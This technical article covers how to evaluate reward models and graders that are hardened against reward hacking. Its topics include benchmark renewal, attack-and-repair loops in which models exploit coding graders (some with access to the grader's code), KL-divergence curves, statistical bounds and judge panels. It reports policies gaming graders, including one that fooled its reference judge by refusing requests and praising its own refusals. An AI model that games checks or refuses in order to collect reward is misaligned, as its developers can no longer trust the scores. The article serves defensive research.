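| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1% | 57.0–58.5% | 49.2–50.0% |

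"Matched" means that the reward model came from the same family of language models as the policy and that its training data included similar prompts. The eight matched models are those mentioned earlier, where the lowest scorer produced the best policy. Their benchmark scores spanned 13 points and had a correlation of about −0.2 with policy results, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight models. The benchmark did identify the worst reward models, but differences between scores above about 50% did not predict policy results.

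Mismatched reward models did worse despite their high scores. The one with the highest score of all 17, 72.6%, was also the best at picking among 16 responses, but the policy trained on it reached only 54.5%, barely better than before training.

For best-of-16 selection, the correlation with RewardBench 2 was 0.87. The contrast with policy training arises partly because the 113 models varied far more in quality than the eight matched ones. Among those eight, the correlation for best-of-16 selection was only about 0.35.

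The policy results also come from the best checkpoint of each run. This is a reasonable way to compare usable policies, but it leaves out any later decline, so the experiment can't show which reward models would have resisted overoptimization longest.

*R-Align* (2026) describes two judges for which that difference was large. They scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and the reward rose steadily in training with both, but the policy trained on the second judge collapsed. Shang and colleagues trained four language models on 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement in reference reward was below 0.4, even when they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They then stopped counting a ranking error if every worse answer still scored below the policy's average, since training would not favor such answers.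 The correlation usually improved but stayed below 0.4. Their reference was another reward model, so these figures depend on that model's scores.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warns that optimizing for one reward model benchmark may lower results on others. It also reports that reward models with higher scores didn't reliably produce better policies.

No comparable study has trained policies on reward models with a range of robustness scores, so these results from accuracy benchmarks apply to robustness suites only by analogy.

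### Five ways to renew a suite

The easiest option is to write new items using the benchmark's original method. This exposes reward models that have memorized particular items and keeps scores roughly comparable, but it won't expose a defense that has overfitted to the method itself. Rewriting old items, as reWordBench does with RewardBench, is also weaker because the content and the correct rankings are already public.

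New attack families are a better test of whether protection generalizes, but maintainers have to keep finding them because developers can train on each family once it is public. A new family may also be too weak to be informative, as the inserted sentences were.

Private test sets prevent direct training on the items, but repeated scoring still leaks information, as with any reused holdout set. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could criticize GPT-4's role in RewardBench's labels because the benchmark was public. If a reward model runs on its developer's servers, the organizer must send the private items there to test it.

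Dated benchmark versions let developers show that their training data are older than the test. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for instance, collected all its training tasks before the release of Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, two of the benchmarks it reports. But a recent release date protects only new material, and RewardBench reused prompts that had been public for some time. The date of the training data can also mislead. RewardBench's maintainers suspected that the overlap in the Skywork data came from Llama-3.1-405B, which had written the affected prompts and may have seen the originals in training. A date check should therefore include any language model that generated training data.

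The most demanding way to renew a benchmark is to generate a new suite against each reward model, which amounts to an adaptive attack. Developers cannot train on such a suite in advance, but the result depends on the attacker as much as on the reward model. If the attack success rate rises from 10% one year to 20% the next, the reward model could have gotten worse or the attacker could have gotten better.

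### Keeping scores comparable

Every form of renewal except the first makes results hard to compare over time. Maintainers can run old models on the new version to estimate how much harder it is. This works best with log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the score, because a point is harder to gain near 100% than near 60%. GPT-4o's log-odds fell by 1.26 between the two versions of RewardBench. INF-ORM scored 76.5% on the new version, or 1.18 in log-odds. Adding 1.26 gives 2.44, so its expected score on the original is 92.0%. Its actual score was 95.1%, about 3 points higher. The gap is nearly 5 points if Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used instead of GPT-4o. The calculation assumes that the new version is harder by the same amount for every model, so the gap could reflect differences in the models' strengths as well as overfitting.

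Old models aren't always available, especially if a company has withdrawn them. Anchor items, which are old items kept in the new version, allow comparisons without rerunning those models. Suppose a 2025 reward model resisted 80% of the exploits in its suite and a 2026 model resists 80% of those in a new suite. If the two suites share 200 exploits, of which the first model resisted 80% and the second 90%, the later model did better on the same material and the new suite is probably harder.

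Developers can also train on anchor items, which would make progress look faster than it is. Keeping half of the items private lets evaluators estimate this inflation. If a model improves by 10 points on the public half and 4 on the private half, and the halves are equally difficult, about 6 points of the public gain are inflation.

Testers can track how defenses against adaptive attacks change by running the same attacker every year with fixed instructions and a fixed budget. Each year they also run the strongest attacker available to measure how vulnerable the reward model is now.

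### Repeated attack and repair

Two studies from 2026 attacked and repaired graders over many rounds. These graders are mostly programs that test a coding agent's work, not learned reward models. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), one language model looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a second patches the grader, and a solver checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The loop runs for up to ten rounds, with extra rounds that share patches across tasks.

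On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the loop's apparently complete success was measured on a static suite of attacks. Gemini 3 Flash did the attacking and patching in the loop. Zhong and colleagues collected attempts once from two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and scored the same programs against every version of the grader. The attempts fooled the original grader 76% and 61% of the time, respectively, and none fooled the versions from round 8 onward. However, the loop's own attacker was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds. Even for this suite, zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

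The final patched KernelBench grader also rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models. To save time, the loop had used a single reference solution as its solver. Relaxing two of the defenses raised acceptance to 92% and 98% while still blocking the collected attacks. Progress was also uneven. With the same relaxation applied to each round, Gemini's success rate rose from 2% at round 2 to 61% at round 5, then fell to zero at round 8.

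Results were weaker on 77 varied command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17%, and from 50% to 39% when it received descriptions of published exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues extended the method in October 2026 in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved each grader to a separate environment that the agent can't modify, and then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked them. In some of these attacks, Opus 5 could read the grader's code.

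| Stage | Success without the code | Success with the code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graders | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate environment only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The success rate of attacks without the code barely fell after round 5, while the success rate of attacks with it was still falling at round 15. A tester who ran only attacks without the code might have stopped after five rounds.

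Moving the graders to a separate environment looked most effective when tested with attacks based on published exploits, whose success rate fell by 77 points, from 95.4% to 18.3%. The success rate fell by 40 points for attacks made without these exploits as hints, and by only 3 points for attacks that could read the code.

The repairs held up well against stronger attackers that couldn't see the code, but poorly against those that could. The ranges below cover GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after hardening.

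| Tasks | Success without the code | Success with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | 8–12% | 40–63% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 0–2% | 44–81% |
| SETA, automatically generated tasks (155) | 20–35% | 66–74% |

Before hardening, Opus 5 had exploited 295 of these tasks without seeing the grader's code. Afterward, 201 of them withstood three attempts each. Hardening helped, but a grader that can be exploited on one attempt in five would withstand three attempts about half the time. A policy in training doesn't normally see the grader's code either, but it makes far more than three attempts. Neither study trained a policy on the hardened graders.

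Zeng and colleagues also tested whether fresh attacks after each repair are worth the effort. For comparison, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and repaired the grader once. Both methods included checks on honest solutions. With access to the code, Opus 5 then succeeded in attacking the grader 83.3% of the time after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Some of the full loop's advantage may come from making more repairs rather than from the fresh attacks. Repairing the grader several times with the same fixed collection would separate the two effects.

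These results may not carry over to learned reward models, which are harder to repair. A programmer can add a check to a test program without changing the rest of the code, but retraining a reward model can change its score for any answer, including exploits fixed in an earlier round. A loop for reward models would therefore have to retest all previous exploits after every round.

*ARES* (2026) attacks and repairs a learned reward model, then uses RewardBench as one check of the repair. Accuracy on the benchmark's Do-Not-Answer items, which test whether a reward model favors refusing harmful requests, rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. The researchers conclude that the repair generalized to held-out adversarial prompts. However, the benchmark has only 136 such items, all public since 2024, and the rise amounts to about 22 of them. A new search for attacks on the repaired reward model would be a stronger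 test.

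## What to report about a defended reward model

A developer who publishes a defense should report the five results in the table below, each of which guards against a different mistake.

| Result | Details to include | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Suite scores before and after the defense | Accuracy on original and rewritten items, number of items and families | Crediting a smaller accuracy drop to robustness when the model just got worse |
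| Attack success on each held-out family | How the tester chose the families, success before the defense | Taking protection against one mechanism for general protection |
| Adaptive attack | Access, budget, success criterion, the same attack on the undefended model | Taking a weak search for a strong defense |
| Policy training | Both scores against KL divergence, every seed, the undefended model under identical settings | Missing overoptimization that starts late or in only some runs |
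| Reference reward | Any role it had in training, its agreement with people on the final policy's outputs | Trusting a judge that the policy has also learned to fool |

Access means what the attacker can see, such as only the model's scores or its gradients as well. The budget is the number of responses the attacker may score per prompt. Testers should report results for at least two budgets, since Tamber and colleagues' retriever looked almost fully protected at a small one. Testers should also count how often an exploit outscores the policy's average answer, because the policy gains from any exploit that does.

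Few published defenses include the fourth result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and found only seven that tested a defense against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. Their protocol includes the verifier's error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

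### Reading a policy-training curve

The curve's horizontal axis is the KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats per response. The vertical axis shows two average scores on the same held-out prompts, one from the reward model and one from the reference. Raw reward scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues subtract the starting policy's average from each reward model's scores, which makes both curves start at zero and removes any constant bias in either set of scores. They also rescale the scores to make them comparable.

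The first number to report is the KL divergence at which the reward model's gain exceeds the reference gain by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin is necessary because optimization always selects partly for noise, which opens a small gap even without exploits. The peak reference reward shows how good a policy the developer could get by stopping at the right time. The gap at the end of optimization shows how misleading the reward model's score becomes if the developer keeps going.

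In the invented example below, defenses C and D have identical suite scores.

| Test | No defense | Defense C | Defense D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit suite, attack success | 46% | 4% | 4% |
| Accuracy on original pairs | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy on rewritten pairs | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| Held-out family, attack success | 41% | 36% | 17% |
| Adaptive attack, 50 scored attempts per prompt | 71% | 62% | 20% |
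| Adaptive attack, 1,000 scored attempts per prompt | 97% | 95% | 66% |

The developer then trains policies on all three reward models, with five seeds each. Each cell gives the reward model's average gain, followed by the reference gain.

| KL divergence | No defense | Defense C | Defense D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.50, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.43 | 0.45, 0.40 |
| 10 nats | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.82, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.65 |
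| 20 nats | 1.30, 0.35 | 1.25, 0.55 | 1.10, 0.92 |
| 30 nats | 1.60, 0.05 | 1.55, 0.25 | 1.30, 0.95 |
| 40 nats | 1.80, −0.20 | 1.75, 0.00 | 1.45, 0.85 |

With a margin of 0.2, the scores have diverged at 10 nats without a defense, at 20 nats with defense C and at 30 nats with defense D. In the same order, the peak reference gains are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95, and the final gaps are 2.00, 1.75 and 0.60. Defense C helps a little, but a policy trained on it to 40 nats ends up no better than it started. Defense D keeps most of the improvement, although the policy's reference reward is also falling by the end.

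C and D have the same reference gain at 10 nats, so an experiment that stopped there would have missed the difference between them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes how performance can look acceptable at small KL divergences and then collapse when a reward model is inaccurate only among high-scoring responses. The curve should therefore extend well past the undefended model's peak.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a real comparison of this kind, plotted against training steps. The defense hides a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step. On science questions, the reference score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5% without the defense and 69.8% when it hid about half of the criteria. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the score was 50.4% without the defense and 57.4% with it. The defense therefore added about 2 points for a developer who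 could stop at the peak and 7 for one who kept training.

Averages over seeds can hide a collapse, so developers should plot every run. A small set of runs can also miss the problem entirely. If half of runs collapse, as with Li and colleagues' undefended judge on competition mathematics, a set of three will show no collapse one time in eight. If 30% collapse, even a set of five will show none 17% of the time.

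Identical settings can also be unfair if the defense compresses the reward model's scores. The same KL coefficient β then holds the policy closer to its starting point, so the defense looks safer at each training step. Plotting results against KL divergence reduces this problem, as does trying the same range of coefficients for both reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used coefficients from 0.005 to 0.1 for four policies. Every 50 steps, it also measured how often the reward model and the reference agreed on which of the current policy's responses was better. Falling agreement shows that the reward model is becoming less accurate on the policy's current responses.

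### What zero successes show

If an attack succeeds on a share p of independent attempts, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The 50 failed attempts against the hardened Omni-Judge give a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the attack success rate, and the 807 against Qwen3-30B give a bound of 0.37%. Even the lower rate could matter in training, because a policy that wrote exploits at that rate would produce about 185 in 50,000 responses. Lowering the bound to one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 failed attempts.

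The same formula applies to training runs. Li and colleagues saw no collapses in 20 runs with their hardened judge, which is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 14% if we pool the runs from both sets of problems. Zero collapses in five runs would be compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

The formula requires independent attempts, so 807 attempts that share a few strings or prompts provide less evidence than the bound implies. The formula also fails if the developer keeps retraining until an attack finds nothing. If the true success rate stays at 2% through every retraining, each round of 50 attempts has a 36% chance of no successes, and there is a 74% chance that at least one of three rounds will have none. A fresh attack after the last round of training avoids this bias.

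Even a valid bound covers only the attack that the tester ran, with its budget, starting points and judge. Repeating the same search gives a more precise estimate of its success rate but no evidence about exploits it can't reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical model in which the starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. Under strong optimization of one flawed reward, adjusting the whole output distribution led to a true reward of 0.40, and selecting among samples pushed it toward 0.10. A more restricted search ended at 0.60, so a tester who used only that search would have thought the reward was safe. A second flawed reward had an equally large maximum error, but the restricted search could reach it, and the true reward fell to 0.04.

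### Finding a reference that the policy can't fool

All of these measurements depend on the reference reward. If the policy has learned to exploit the reference too, both curves rise together and the final gap looks small.

Checkable answers are the easiest reference to use and the hardest to game, but they exist only for some tasks, and checkers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers written in different notation. A policy that changed only its notation could therefore appear to get worse. Checking a sample of rejected answers by hand would reveal this. A check of the final answer also misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right result.

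Human raters can judge open-ended answers, and the policy hasn't trained against them, but they are expensive. With 200 responses per checkpoint, the invented example would require 15,000 judgments, or 6,000 if people rated only the peak and the last checkpoint of each run. Raters can also miss errors outside their expertise or prefer confident but wrong answers, so they should have relevant knowledge and time to check facts.

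A stronger language model is cheaper than people as a reference judge, but still expensive. Yang and colleagues' reference judge cost 20 times as much as their training judge, so they ran it only every 20 steps. They look for the reference score falling while the training score rises, because a constant bias can't cause that. Such a bias could explain a gap between the two scores, so they draw no conclusions from the gap's size. They acknowledge that their test doesn't rule out a reference judge whose errors change as the policy changes.

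In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy fooled its reference model by refusing requests and praising its own refusals. The reference score rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. The researchers rewrote the reference model's instructions to target the trick, but it still worked. They read more than 100 outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. A sudden jump in the reference score is therefore a reason to read outputs, even if the two scores agree.

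The reference model had also helped to train the judges used as rewards. Policies earned high scores from the reference when the judges had learned from its written reasoning, but not when the judges had learned only from its scores. A reference should therefore have no role in training, including as a source of labels, explanations or exploits. Keeping the reference out of training isn't enough, though, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in it.

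### How many opinions a panel provides

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, recommend using a panel of judges that the policy never saw in training. Their survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies suggests scoring the outputs at every checkpoint twice, once with the training verifier and once with the panel. Testers should report how many of the outputs that the training verifier accepted are rejected by the panel. This resembles the exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues used, but it covers all accepted outputs and not only new credits. Wan and colleagues also recommend reporting

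panel gain / training verifier gain,

where both gains run from the first checkpoint to the last. A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio means that the panel considers the policy worse than before. If the reference in the invented example is such a panel, the ratio is −0.11 without a defense, 0 with C and 0.59 with D. The ratio is unstable when the training verifier's gain is small, so both gains should accompany it. Wan and colleagues propose this protocol for robots, where nobody has yet run the corresponding experiment.

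A panel is less independent than its size suggests, because language models make many of the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, n judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, and on no dataset did the panel clearly beat its best member.

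More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three leading models from different companies judged 400 answer pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

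Those studies used ordinary test items, and judges may do worse on outputs from an attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges of harmful content with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than chance. For some kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous and wrong. People labeled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most easy refusals. But testers face the same difficulty when they decide whether apparent attack successes are real.

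The same paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of claimed successes that people confirm. If a judge reports 60% success and people confirm 70% of a random sample of those successes, the corrected rate is 42%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. People should also check some of the reported failures, because precision doesn't account for successes that the judge missed.

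For open-ended tasks, the best affordable approach is probably to use a panel at every checkpoint and human raters at the peak and final checkpoints. The raters shouldn't know which reward model each answer came from. They should also assess some answers without a rubric, since Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rated the trained policy higher with rubrics and the original policy higher without them. If the human raters disagree with the panel about the final policy, the panel's scores can't support the claim that the defense worked.

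### Cost and dependence on the training setup

Policy training takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate defense. In Liu and colleagues' setup, one run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs (7,680 GPU-hours), with half of the GPUs used for the judge. Running three seeds with a defense and three without would take about 46,000 GPU-hours. Some defenses also take a lot of compute to build. Adv-RM, for example, tripled the total compute of a training run.

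A best-of-n curve takes less compute, so it can serve as a first test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) sampled up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to about 5 nats. A tester can generate these responses once and reuse them for every defense, because the policy never changes. Of the three models, the standard reward model gave its own picks the highest scores, but its picks received the lowest scores from the reference. The test can still miss rare exploits, since an exploit found in one in 10,000 responses would appear among 405 samples for only 4% of prompts.

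Other methods try to predict the result before training. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) estimates how human ratings will change at small KL divergences. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that better reward models generally agreed more closely with an expert reward. Such predictions can help developers choose which defenses to test further, but they can't replace a long run, because C and D began to differ only after 10 nats.

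For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues also reduced the cost of monitoring a run. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those answers fell when the rubric was removed. In all four runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Measuring it requires no judge, so developers could use it to decide which checkpoints to send to an expensive panel.

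A training curve may hold only for the setup that produced it. Some evidence suggests that curves carry over. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak reference reward at nearly the same KL divergence. But the judge general-verifier failed in one setup and worked well in another. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so results for other model families are scarce. Developers should test the setup they will use in practice and add a second model family before making a general claim.

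### What a suite score can support

Static suites remain useful because they take little enough compute to run after every change to a reward model. Retraining can bring back an exploit that an earlier version rejected, and a fixed suite detects this within minutes. Developers should add each newly discovered exploit to this regression suite, but keep the held-out exploit families separate so that they don't influence training.

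A failed suite item proves that the reward model has a particular weakness, while a pass shows only that it handles that item. If the items are a random sample from a known family, the score also estimates how the reward model will do on the rest of that family. The score can't support the claim that the reward model is robust in general, or that a policy trained on it will improve. A developer who has run only a suite could accurately write, "The reward model rejected 480 of 500 new exploits from the five families used in its training."
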